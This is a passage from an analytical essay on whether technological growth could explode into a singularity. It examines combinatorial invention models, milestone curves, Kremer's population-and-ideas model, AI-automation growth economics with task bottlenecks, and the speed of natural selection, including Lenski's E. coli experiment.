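For the first half of this history, growth looks almost exponential, at a little over 1 per cent per unit of time. Larger combinations then contribute more to growth than single changes and pairs, and the doubling time falls sharply. In the growth equation e is fixed, but here its equivalent rises with M, from about 0.05 at the start to 0.6 when there are 100 things and 4 when there are 500.

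Steel and colleagues also analyse a version in which new things appear one at a time, at random. They prove that if nothing disappears, the number of things reaches infinity in a finite time with probability one. For the same values of a and M₀, this takes 242 time units on average, with a standard deviation of 12.

Extinction can prevent an explosion, but it rarely delays one for long. *The TAP equation* (Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that starts with two items and explodes after 85 steps. If 0.4 per cent of the items disappear at each step, the explosion comes after 167 steps, and if 1 per cent disappear, it never comes. The paper also studies a version in which changing single items is much easier than combining them. Growth is then almost exactly exponential for about 200 steps before it turns upward with essentially no warning. If technology worked like that,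 a century of steady growth would be no evidence against a coming singularity.

The step-by-step equation never reaches infinity, because each step adds a finite number of things. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024) point out in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* that only the continuous version diverges, and they advise caution about any date derived from it.

It is less clear how much an explosion depends on old things staying useful. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2016), in *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation*, add ageing to a model of this kind. In their model, a singularity can emerge when inventors can still draw on old inventions, but only under some conditions.

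The most ambitious application is to the Industrial Revolution. Historians have explained it by Calvinism, English institutions after 1688 and the exploitation of workers, among many other things. In *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) think it may have needed no special cause. In their model, people tinker with up to four goods at a time, with a fixed chance of producing a better one. The same process has run for at least 200,000 years and was bound to produce a long flat stretch and then a takeoff. Bad government can delay the takeoff by lowering the chance of success, but it can't stop it. They illustrate bad government with a Roman story about an emperor who kills the inventor of unbreakable glass to protect the price of gold.

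The model follows world output from AD 1 to 2015 fairly well. This shows that tinkering could have produced the Industrial Revolution, but it is weak evidence that tinkering did, because Koppl and colleagues chose several parameters to fit that same record. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) makes the much broader claim that the TAP equation roughly describes the growing complexity of molecules, living species and human tools. But many equations produce a long flat line followed by a steep rise, so a rough fit to three histories doesn't show that they share a cause.

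### Someone has to test them

The economist Martin Weitzman built a combinatorial model twenty years before Koppl and colleagues did, and reached a different conclusion. In "Recombinant Growth" (1998) he compared research to an agricultural station that crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones. The number of possible crosses soon outgrows any exponential. But the station has to grow and test each new plant, and it has only so many fields. Weitzman concluded that people will never run out of possible ideas, so the ultimate limit on growth may be their ability to turn those ideas into usable ones.

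The arithmetic supports his argument. A thousand goods make about 41 billion groups of four. Ten thousand goods make about 416 trillion, which is more than 50,000 for every person alive. In the TAP equation, the fraction of combinations that succeed depends only on how many goods each one contains, so it doesn't fall when the number of untried combinations outgrows the number of people who could try them. Cortês and colleagues mention this problem and suggest a version in which the number of inventors limits how many inventions they can generate and test, but they leave it for later work.

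Suppose 1,000 teams each test ten combinations a year, and one in a hundred works. They produce 100 new things a year whether a million or a trillion combinations remain untested. To speed up, they need more teams, cheaper tests or better guesses about what to test.

Intelligence matters here because an engineer who can see that a design will fail doesn't have to build it to find out. If good theory raises the success rate from one in a hundred to one in ten, the same teams produce 1,000 new things a year. But that is a one-time increase. For growth to keep accelerating, the guesses or the tests would have to keep improving. Those who think a singularity needs machine intelligence will say that smarter machines would provide that improvement.

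Evolution can test many variations at little expense and raise the share that work, without foresight. Natural selection runs an enormous number of tests at once, since every bacterium in a large population is a trial, and no one has to plan or pay for them. Markets do something similar when millions of customers try a product. Erden describes how organisms keep their basic processes intact inside loosely connected modules. New arrangements are then more likely to work because they can reuse parts that already do. An engine that fits many vehicles has the same advantage.

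Parallel testing grows only as fast as the population doing it, and running more physical trials at once doesn't make each one faster. Modules help only until the population has tried every easy arrangement of them. Weitzman's argument shows that a large supply of combinations isn't enough to cause an explosion, but it leaves open whether better testing has to come from a mind.

### Curves through all of history

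Other researchers look for the acceleration in the historical record. Kurzweil plotted major events since the origin of life, with the time before the present on one axis and the time until the next event on the other, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line, and the intervals shrink from two billion years between the first life and complex cells to fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

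The physicist Alexander Panov did something similar in 2005 with a list of turning points in the history of life and civilisation. He found that each phase was about 2.7 times shorter than the one before, and calculated that the series would converge at about 2004. In 2018 the Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev reanalysed Panov's list and another that Kurzweil had used. His curves rise to infinity in 2027 and 2029. Korotayev expected the acceleration to give way to a slowdown around those dates, rather than progress to become infinite.

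Bellina and colleagues fit two lists of this kind and arrive at the same years. For one list, the number of milestones per year is 2.054/(2029 − t), where t is the calendar year. They derive this form from the TAP equation by assuming that any combination of earlier milestones could matter. But the list includes the origin of the Milky Way and the emergence of democracy, which are unlikely to be ingredients in the same sense as gliders and engines.

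The formula also predicts a milestone about every 490 years in 1029, every 49 years in 1929 and every five years in 2019. By late 2026 it predicts about one a year, and the formula for the other list predicts several. Even with AI advancing so fast, nobody could easily name several events a year on the scale of the Cambrian explosion or the invention of agriculture.

The main objection is that the curve comes from how people choose the milestones. They know recent history in much more detail than ancient history, and they divide it more finely. A historian might pick three events from the last hundred years, three from the previous nine hundred, three from the nine thousand before that, and so on. The gaps between events would then shrink in proportion to their distance from the present, and the points would fall on a line like Kurzweil's whatever happened in the past. The apparent singularity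 would be close to the year the historian is writing. One of the lists Kurzweil uses comes from the physicist Theodore Modis, who merged events from other lists into 28 milestones, an average of about three for every factor of ten in time.

Kurzweil replies that the line doesn't depend on his selection, because fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, show the same trend. This rules out a personal quirk, but the lists could still share a bias, since everyone who wrote them was human and lived at about the same time. The milestones lead from the first cells through mammals and apes to us, whereas a history of beetles would have different milestones. A better test would be to fit the same curve to lists compiled in 1800 or 1900. Those lists should also point to the 2020s if the acceleration is real, but to dates soon after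 their own time if it comes from the choice of events.

Measured quantities avoid much of this problem because no historian picked them for their importance. Bellina and colleagues also looked at American patents. The number of patents rose very rapidly until about 1860, but since then it has grown roughly exponentially, which means e is close to zero. The number of different technology codes, which classify the technologies a patent uses, grew only linearly until about 1980. So invention may well work by combination without leading to a singularity. If the basic ingredients increase by the same amount every year, the number of possible combinations doubles at regular intervals rather than at ever shorter ones. Patents are an imperfect measure, since they depend on the law and most of them are worth very little.

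Energy use gives more support to the evolutionary view. Chaisson (2014), in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, measures complexity by the energy that flows through each gram of a system every second. This measure rises from stars to plants and animals to human societies. He estimates that our ancestors used about 2,000 kilocalories per person per day three million years ago. Hunter-gatherers 300,000 years ago used 4,000, farmers 10,000 years ago used 12,000, and people in industrial societies 200 years ago used 35,000. The average today is 55,000. The doubling time for energy use per person between these points falls from 2.7 million years to about 180,000, then to 6,300 and then to about 300.

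The figures for early societies are rough, and somebody still had to choose the stages, but the acceleration is far too large to be an estimation error. That doesn't mean the acceleration will continue. Chaisson is sceptical of forecasts because chance always plays a part in evolution, and he warns that waste heat alone could eventually limit the growth of energy use.

### Human minds in the record

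The strongest objection to the evolutionary view, which applies even if all of these curves are sound, is that every acceleration since the invention of writing has involved human minds. People copied the manuscripts, designed the presses and decided which engines to build. They also produced almost all of the increase in Chaisson's figures for energy use. The record therefore can't show what copying and selection would have done to technology without intelligence.

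The theories have the same problem. In Kurzweil's account, technology comes after brains and depends on them. Koppl and colleagues contrast the tinkerer with the engineer, who plans ahead, but they trace the Industrial Revolution to human propensities to "tinker, talk and trade". Their tinkerers can also recognise a better product, and only improvements count as new goods in the model. Steel and colleagues describe people who look for combinations that might serve a purpose and then test them, which is already guided search. The fixed success rates in these models summarise whatever human intelligence contributes.

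The history of technology is no evidence that progress could accelerate without minds. A defender of the evolutionary view can reply that progress accelerated while brains barely changed, so something else must have caused the acceleration. But minds could still be necessary for it, just as a forest fire needs oxygen even though it spreads faster and faster while the oxygen in the air hardly changes.

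Before humans existed, evolution produced new means of inheritance and variation without human thought, so the first premise of the evolutionary argument is sound. But its major innovations came hundreds of millions of years apart, and the evidence that these gaps shortened comes from the lists of milestones that are easiest to doubt. Even then, evolution did not work entirely without minds, because animals with brains influenced it by choosing their mates and prey.

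It may not be possible to separate evolution and intelligence cleanly. Erden notes that a growing brain produces far more connections than it needs and keeps only some of them, and that several theories explain thinking as variation and selection among patterns of neural activity. Those theories are still speculative. If one of them is right, human intelligence is a fast evolutionary process, but this wouldn't show that evolution is enough without intelligence, because the process would still need a brain to run in. To learn what selection can do alone, researchers need cases that involve no thinking, such as bacteria in a flask or simple programs that copy themselves.

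## The view that more workers are enough, without smarter ones

Technology could also accelerate because more and more people work on it. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output can feed more people. This loop doesn't require each generation to be smarter than the last. Economists who apply the idea to AI argue that machines with ordinary human ability would be enough for explosive growth, provided that somebody can copy them in large numbers.

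### People and ideas

The loop works because any number of people can use an idea at once. Only one farmer can use a plough at a time, but a thousand villages can use the idea of a plough, and inventing it for all of them takes no more effort than inventing it for one. When a population doubles, it has twice as many potential inventors, and everyone can benefit from all their inventions.

The economist Michael Kremer turned this into a model of the whole of human history. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, makes three assumptions. The first is that output depends on technology A and population p, while land is fixed:

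Y = A·p^α

Since α is less than 1, each extra farmer on the same land adds less food than the one before. If α is 2/3, twice as many farmers grow only about 1.6 times as much food.

The second assumption, from Thomas Malthus, is that when income per person rises above a certain level, population grows until income per person falls back to that level. Income per person is Y/p = A·p^(α−1), so holding it constant makes p proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If α is 2/3, a 1 per cent improvement in technology eventually supports about 3 per cent more people.

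The third is that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, however many people there are. Technology then grows at the rate g·p, where g is the average person's research productivity. Putting the three together gives:

growth rate of p = (growth rate of A)/(1−α) = g·p/(1−α)

dp/dt = [g/(1−α)]·p²

This is the growth equation with e equal to 1, so growth is hyperbolic. But g is constant, which means people are no better at inventing at the end than at the beginning, and doubling times shrink only because there are more people.

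Kremer compared this with estimates of world population going back to one million BC. He found that the annual growth rate was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people. The table shows some of his figures, with today's added at the end. Each growth rate is the average from that date to the next one in his data.

| Year | Population (millions) | Actual growth per year | Growth at 0.52 points per billion |
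|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 0.00007% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| Today | 8,300 | 0.83% | 4.3% |

Between the first row and 1960, population rose about 24,000-fold and its growth rate about 6,800-fold. The rule is far from exact, especially in prehistory, when growth was several times faster than it implies. It also depends on numbers that nobody recorded at the time. Kremer got similar results from three other sets of estimates, and from only the data after 200 BC. But in an online debate, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a contributor who had written a paper on the question admitted that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may add little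 to a verbal argument.

The population record is also relevant to the evolutionary view, because technology might have accelerated by building on itself, regardless of the number of inventors. Kremer calculated that for this explanation to fit history, the growth rate of technology would have to rise with the cube of its level. He estimated that technology had roughly doubled since the Second World War, so its growth rate should have risen eightfold, but no such increase occurred. This is evidence against a theory in which combinations multiply without anyone to try them, but not against Weitzman's version, in which growth depends on how many ideas people can test.

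### Regions that the sea cut off

Kremer's most interesting evidence comes from the end of the last ice age. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges that had connected parts of the world. The Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island then had almost no contact with one another until about 1500. If more people produce more ideas, technology should have advanced faster in the larger regions.

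By 1500, larger regions had more advanced technology. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas, with their cities, farming and calendars, and then Australia. Tasmania came fourth and, according to Kremer, lacked boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles. Flinders Island ranked fifth, and its last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to a region's size, the chance of all five falling in this order would be 1 in 120.

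| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to fit it) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The model correctly implies that population density would hardly change in Australia and Tasmania, but its figure for the Americas is more than six times too low.

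The odds of 1 in 120 make luck an unlikely explanation, but a large region could have advantages other than a larger population, such as more wild plants and animals that people could domesticate, which Jared Diamond thought gave Eurasia its lead. Still, the people in all five places belonged to one species with the same kind of brain, so this is a rare case in which technology diverged enormously while intelligence stayed the same. Population size may also matter for keeping knowledge, since the Tasmanians once made bone tools and later lost the ability.

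### Friday the thirteenth

Kremer wasn't the first to fit a hyperbola to human population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. They were electrical engineers, and they reasoned that animals compete with one another as their numbers grow, whereas people can communicate and so work together against nature. A larger population might therefore grow faster. The curve that fitted best was:

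N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The formula gives an infinite population at t = 2026.87, or Friday, 13 November 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years. They wrote that people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve, because technology had always kept up with the need for food.

They also claimed that Napoleon could have worked out the date to within 30 years. Kremer's figures don't support this. A hyperbola through his estimates for AD 1 and 1800 diverges in about 2220, and one through AD 1 and 1900 diverges in about 2120. So the predicted date depends a good deal on when the forecaster makes the fit. But in both cases it was centuries away. If the singularity were an illusion caused by people dividing recent history more finely, the predicted date would be close to the forecaster's own time.

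For a while the real population was larger than the formula predicted. In 1960 the formula implied growth of 1.5 per cent a year, and the actual rate was 2 per cent. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) dates the peak in the growth rate to 1963. By 1980 growth had fallen below the formula's rate, and, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), the population itself fell behind in about 1993. For the middle of 2026 the formula gives about 480 billion people. *All countries*, a table from the French population institute INED, puts the actual number at 8.3 billion, with growth of 0.83 per cent a year and an average of 2.23 children per woman. The UN (2024) expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, followed by a slight decline.

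Von Foerster and his coauthors calculated that people would have to halve the birth rate to keep the population steady, and they thought this would be extraordinarily difficult to arrange. The birth rate has since fallen by slightly more than half. China used compulsion, but in most countries parents chose to have fewer children.

Kremer shows why the loop could be expected to end like this. People can't reproduce infinitely fast, so once technology improves quickly enough, population can't keep up and income per person rises. Extra income leads to more surviving children when people are poor, but to fewer when they are rich, because parents' time is then worth more and they spend more on each child's education. The loop therefore made people rich enough that population stopped growing with output. In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2019) dates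 this change to 1960 and adds that AI could revive the loop by turning money into researchers.

### A curve or a series of steps

Output kept growing after population growth slowed, so it might be a better measure of the loop. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a hyperbolic model with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. The estimates start at $1.6 billion, based on four million people with a subsistence income of $400 each, and reach about $74 trillion in 2019. In the fitted model, output almost certainly reaches infinity, with a median date of 2047, although Roodman had hoped that the randomness would make this possible but not inevitable.

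Roodman also tested how well the model could forecast each period from earlier data. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 per cent of the model's simulations, and output since 1990 has been persistently low relative to them. This is a reason to distrust the 2047 date. The doubling time of world output has also not been shrinking for the past half century. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post on the history of doubling times, lists a doubling that took 15 years and ended in 1975, whereas the doubling from 2000 to 2019 took 19 years.

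In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Robin Hanson describes world output as a succession of three steady growth rates rather than a single curve. The hunters' economy doubled about every 224,000 years and the farmers' about every 909. In his preferred model, the industrial economy will eventually double every 6.3 years. Each economy grows more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If there is another and it follows the pattern, it will double roughly every two weeks. *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post, predicts that within a century or so the economy will be doubling every month or faster.

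Hanson explains the steps from hunting to farming to industry without requiring better brains. He suggests that each mode of growth may become possible only when the economy is large or dense enough. But three modes are very few to extrapolate from, and nobody has yet observed industry growing at its full rate. In Hanson's model, industry overtakes farming in 2020, when growth is halfway between the two modes' rates, at about 5.5 per cent a year. Actual growth from 2000 to 2019 was about 3.7 per cent a year.

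In all of these models, growth has accelerated enormously, but their predictions differ on whether it will do so again. To answer that question, knowing what could restore the feedback loop matters more than knowing which curve fits best.

### Workers who can be built

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, argue that AI could repair it. They define explosive growth as 30 per cent a year, about ten times the usual rate. They use a standard production function, in which L is the number of workers and K is capital, such as machines and buildings:

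Y = A·L^0.7·K^0.3

If the number of workers is fixed, doubling the capital raises output by only 23 per cent, and a thousand times as much capital raises it only about eightfold, because there is nobody to operate the additional machines. Investment therefore has diminishing returns, and growth soon depends on new technology.

If a company can build workers, either as software or as robots, investment can increase L and K together. The exponents 0.7 and 0.3 add up to 1, so doubling both workers and capital doubles output. The diminishing returns disappear because they came from the shortage of workers. Output can then keep growing at a constant percentage even without new ideas.

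How fast the economy grows depends on what a digital worker costs. On Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, a country that invests a fifth of its income would grow by 30 per cent a year if a digital worker cost about 15,000 dollars. They estimate that enough computing hardware to match a human brain would cost about the same at 2023 prices, though estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain. If the brain does ten times as much computation as they assume, the worker would cost 150,000 dollars, which is too much for 30 per cent growth. But they expect hardware prices to halve every two and a half years, which would make the same worker sixteen times cheaper after a decade. Their estimate assumes software as efficient as the brain and doesn't include the cost of a robot body.

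Growth of 30 per cent a year would double output every 2.6 years, but it would still be exponential. For doubling times to keep shrinking, some of the new workers must also produce ideas. In Roodman's example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. It invests enough to add one unit to each, so all four double. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation can add four units to each, taking them from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. The generation after that raises output 49-fold. If technology had stayed the same, output would only have doubled each time.

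Ideas become harder to find as technology advances. Roodman's example understates this difficulty, but Erdil and Besiroglu's model allows for it. In their model, growth is hyperbolic if two numbers add up to more than 1. The first is the percentage by which output rises when everything that people can build increases by 1 per cent. The second is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort increases by 1 per cent. They take the second number to be 0.32, from work by Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues on the American economy.

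With a fixed number of workers, the first number is capital's exponent, 0.3, so the sum is 0.62 and there is no explosion. If workers can be built, the first number is 1 and the sum is 1.32, even though ideas get harder to find at the same rate. This answers much of the worry about falling research productivity, at least in theory, because the number of researchers could grow fast enough to make up for it. Some inputs, such as land, can't be built, but if land accounted for a tenth of production, the sum would still be 1.22.

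In Kremer's farming societies, more output led to more workers, because more food meant more children. Rising incomes ended that, and AI would bring it back, with factories and data centres producing the workers instead of families. Hanson modelled this change in 2001 and found that growth could rise from 4.3 per cent a year to about 40 per cent. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed many such models in 2020. The results ranged from a moderate acceleration to infinite output in finite time, depending on factors such as how well capital can replace labour and whether AI can do research.

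In a 2025 essay with Matthew Barnett, Erdil went further, arguing that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary work throughout the economy, not from automating research. This is almost the opposite of Good's picture, in which everything follows from a few brilliant machines. Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett have since founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a financial interest in this view being right.

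### The tasks that are left

The main objection from growth theory is that the tasks machines can't do will hold back the rest. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made this argument in a 2018 paper on AI and growth. They agreed that automating research could in principle produce a singularity. But when machines make some things very cheaply, those things become a small part of the economy, as food did after farming was mechanised. People then spend most of their money on whatever is still slow to produce, and slow progress there limits the growth of the whole economy. This would explain why growth has stayed fairly steady during a century and a half of automation.

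The size of the effect depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Erdil and Besiroglu describe this with a number ρ, which is more negative when tasks are harder to substitute. Suppose machines do their share of the tasks at no cost and without limit, and all human workers move to the remaining fraction f. Output then rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ). The last column of the table shows the extreme case, in which every product needs all tasks in fixed proportions.

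| Tasks left to people | ρ = −1 | ρ = −2 | Fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times | 2.8 times | 2 times |
| 25% | 16 times | 8 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 100 times | 32 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 10,000 times | 1,000 times | 100 times |

Even unlimited machine labour on three quarters of all tasks might raise output only eightfold. If that took fifty years, it would add about 4 percentage points to annual growth, which is a lot by historical standards but far from explosive. The extra growth would stop once the change was complete. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that an outcome like this is possible, for example if AI systems are so unreliable that people have to supervise a quarter of all tasks.

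They think ρ is probably between about −1.2 and −0.14. If so, output could still rise at least 68-fold with a tenth of the tasks left to people. But this range comes from studies of how well capital replaces labour in the American economy, and it may be a poor guide to an economy in which machines do nearly everything. Machine labour is also limited. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the computers in the world could run at most 100 million simulated workers, far fewer than the number of human workers.

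Their best reply is that bottlenecks make the last tasks the most valuable ones to automate. Suppose ρ is −1 and machines take over one more percentage point of all tasks every year. Output grows by 2 per cent in the first year, by 4 per cent a year when half the tasks are left, and by 23 per cent a year when a tenth are left. Growth passes 30 per cent when about 8 per cent of the tasks remain. The theory therefore implies decades of ordinary growth during automation even if an explosion is coming, so such growth is weak evidence against one.

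This works only if machines take over every task. Robots may take much longer than software to learn physical work, and there may be jobs, such as priest or judge, that people never want machines to do. Charles Jones calls the remaining tasks "weak links". In recent work with Christopher Tonetti, he expects them to keep the acceleration slow for decades, even as machines take over more of both production and research. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. That much doubt seems reasonable, because the theory gives very different answers depending on whether a tenth of tasks or none are left to people.

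The bottleneck objection doesn't show that growth needs superintelligence. If machines could do every task as well as a person, there would be no weak links in Jones's sense, although shortages of land, energy or materials could still slow growth. But the objection does show that "human-level" has to mean competent at nearly everything, including research. A machine that does nine tenths of human work brilliantly might contribute less to growth than one that does all of it adequately.

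Human-level workers would still be intelligent. In Kremer's equation, technology grows at the rate g·p, where p is the number of inventors and g is how productive each one is. Doubling the number of inventors therefore has the same effect as making each of them twice as productive, and an AI company could choose whichever was cheaper. But if the workers can't invent anything, g is zero and technology doesn't grow, however many of them there are.

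## How much variation and selection achieve without understanding

Natural selection can improve organisms without any of them inventing anything. Bacteria, for example, cannot think, but they have evolved to live in hot springs and deep inside rocks. A singularity, however, would require improvement to be fast and to keep getting faster.

### How much selection can learn in a generation

Biologists have tried to measure the speed of selection in bits. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, such as which of two variants of a gene a species ends up with. In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura put the maximum speed at about one bit per generation. If every parent leaves two offspring and only one can survive, selection determines which one, and that is one bit of information.

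In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) defends a similar limit that he first derived in 1995. He thinks a species can gain at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation in the long run if each pair of parents has N offspring. A species with eight offspring per pair could gain about two bits per generation, which its immune system, muscles and brain would all have to share. If the brain gained less than one bit per generation, as Worden expects, it gained less than ten kilobytes of new design in two million years (about 80,000 human generations).

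The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999. In his model, a genome is a string of G bits, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good bits. The population doubles every generation, and only the fitter half survives to breed. The population gains at most about one bit of fitness per generation if variation comes from mutation alone, but on the order of √G bits if parents also recombine their genomes.

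Suppose G is 10,000 and the bits start random. The average individual has 5,000 good bits, with a standard deviation of 50. Removing the worse half of the population raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations, or 40 bits. Without recombination, everyone soon descends from the same few individuals and further progress depends on new mutations, so correcting the 5,000 bad bits takes thousands of generations. With recombination, children combine good bits from different parents, which restores most of the spread that selection acts on. The model then reaches a perfect genome in about 250 generations.

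Worden calls MacKay's additive fitness absurd because a protein doesn't work slightly better for each correct letter in its gene, and an eye missing one essential part may not work at all. He is right about those cases, but his objection is weaker where many genes each give a small advantage. If selection keeps the fitter half, only the ranking matters, and multiplying small equal advantages ranks individuals in the same order as adding them.

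*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) proves a more general limit that helps explain the disagreement. The information a population gains per generation can't exceed its size multiplied by a measure of how much fitness varies within it, or twice that if selection acts on both parents. For 10,000 individuals and a variation of 0.01, the limit is 100 bits for an asexual species and 200 for a sexual one. Kimura and Worden got stricter limits because they ignored the role of chance in evolution. Strong selection on a single gene uses up a lot of variation in fitness for each bit gained, whereas weak selection on many genes can gain up to as many bits as there are individuals in the population from the same amount of variation.

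One bit per generation is therefore not a law of nature. Yudkowsky relied on it in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* to argue that mammals reached a ceiling on their genetic information long ago, but computer simulations did not confirm his argument.

Even the generous estimates of how fast selection adds information are low by the standards of technology. Worden puts the human genome at about 10⁸ bits. For a genome of that size, MacKay's model gives roughly 10,000 bits per generation, or about half a page of text every 25 years. A person can write more than that in an hour, although most of what people write hasn't passed any test comparable to natural selection.

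None of these limits rises by itself as evolution proceeds. In MacKay's model, larger genomes gain information faster. If genomes grow in proportion to the information they hold, that information increases at a rate proportional to its own square root, which corresponds to e = −0.5 in the growth equation. Each generation gains more than the last, but each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the one before. Faster growth would require ever larger populations, ever shorter generations or a better way to search.

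### Searches that would never finish

MacKay's model assumes that every correct bit helps. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) studies the opposite case, in which a gene does nothing useful until it is fairly close to a working sequence, and asks how the time to find such a sequence depends on its length. If the search time grows polynomially, doubling the length might multiply the time by four or eight, but if it grows exponentially, every few additional letters double the time, and long genes soon become impossible to find.

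An average bacterial gene has about 1,000 letters. Suppose a new function requires a gene that matches some ideal sequence at at least half of its positions. DNA has four letters, so a random sequence matches at about a quarter of them, and only about one in 10⁶⁴ matches at half or more. Bacteria that divided every 20 minutes for 3.5 billion years would go through about 10¹⁴ generations. If 10³⁰ were alive at a time, a common estimate, there would have been 10⁴⁴ bacteria in all. Even if each had tested a new sequence, they would very probably not have found the function.

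Mutating one letter at a time doesn't solve this problem, because there are more ways to make a good match worse than to make it better. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the search can take exponential time even if it starts only a few steps from the target. Running many searches in parallel doesn't help enough when they start far from the target. Recombination speeds up the search by at most a factor proportional to the length of the gene, so it can still take exponential time.

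They call their solution a regeneration process. Evolution has to start a small, fixed number of steps from the target and return to that starting point repeatedly. Gene duplication can do this, because it keeps producing spare copies of a gene that already does something similar. A gene of 1,000 letters has 3,000 possible single-letter changes. If the target is two particular changes away, the chance that the next two mutations are the right ones is 2/3,000 × 1/3,000, or one in 4.5 million. A large population of bacteria can make that many attempts. Doubling the length of the gene makes the search only four times as long.

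So selection can find new functions efficiently if they are close to existing ones. This agrees with the idea that innovation proceeds through the adjacent possible, but it doesn't imply acceleration, since new functions could be just as far from existing ones after a billion years of evolution as they were at the start.

Useful sequences might also be common enough to find by chance. In 2001 the biologists Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak searched about six trillion random proteins and found four unrelated kinds that bind ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. But their proteins were only 80 amino acids long, and binding a molecule is a simple task. Chatterjee and colleagues doubt that a random search would find useful sequences that are long.

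Evolution may occasionally escape a search that has become too hard by changing what it searches for. *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* (2025) compares the origin of complex cells to a pattern in computer science in which problems get harder as they grow, until a different type of solution becomes available and they get easier. On this account, evolution had trouble finding ever longer proteins, and complex cells made progress by regulating genes in new ways. The evolutionary view depends on events like this, but this is a single example from about two billion years ago, and the comparison with algorithms is only an analogy.

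### Lenski's bacteria

The best measurements of selection over many generations come from an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988. He started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from the same ancestor and kept each in its own flask, with a little glucose as food. Every day someone moves one hundredth of each culture into a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. Each flask holds roughly 500 million bacteria by the end of the day. The bacteria reproduce asexually and don't exchange genes.

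The laboratory freezes a sample every 500 generations. Researchers can thaw the ancestors and grow them in the same flask as their descendants. If the descendants grow 30 per cent faster, their fitness is 1.3.

Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski analysed the first 50,000 generations in 2013. They compared a curve that levels off at a maximum with a power law, which rises forever but ever more slowly. The power law fitted better. When they used only the first 20,000 generations to fit each curve, the power law also predicted the remaining 30,000 well, whereas the other curve predicted too little improvement. The formula is:

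w = (1 + 0.00515·t)^0.095

Here w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations.

| Generations | Years in the laboratory | Fitness from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.2 | 1.13 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1.37 |
| 50,000 | 21 | 1.70 |
| 286,000 | 118 | 2 |
| 422 million | 174,000 | 4 |

The bacteria gained more fitness in their first 5,000 generations than in the next 45,000. In the growth equation this corresponds to an e of about −10.5, so each doubling of fitness takes nearly 1,500 times as long as the one before. Fitness has no visible ceiling, but its growth is almost as far from a singularity as it can be without stopping.

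Later results have mostly confirmed the pattern. In 2015 Lenski and his colleagues added data from 10,000 more generations and over 1,100 contests, and the power law still fit better than a curve with an upper limit. By 2022, when the experiment moved from Michigan to Texas, it had reached about 75,000 generations. In 2024 Alejandro Couce and colleagues disrupted genes throughout the genomes of bacteria from different stages of the experiment. The share of disruptions that were harmful hardly changed over 50,000 generations, but highly beneficial ones became much rarer. Much of the adaptation came from disabling genes, which makes sense because bacteria in a flask don't need most of what helps them survive in a gut.

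The experiment tests whether selection improves its own search. Six of the twelve populations lost some of their ability to repair DNA, and their mutation rates rose, in some cases around a hundredfold. Wiser and colleagues found that these populations adapted only somewhat faster than the others. Most additional mutations are useless or harmful, and lineages carrying different good mutations compete with one another because the bacteria can't recombine them.

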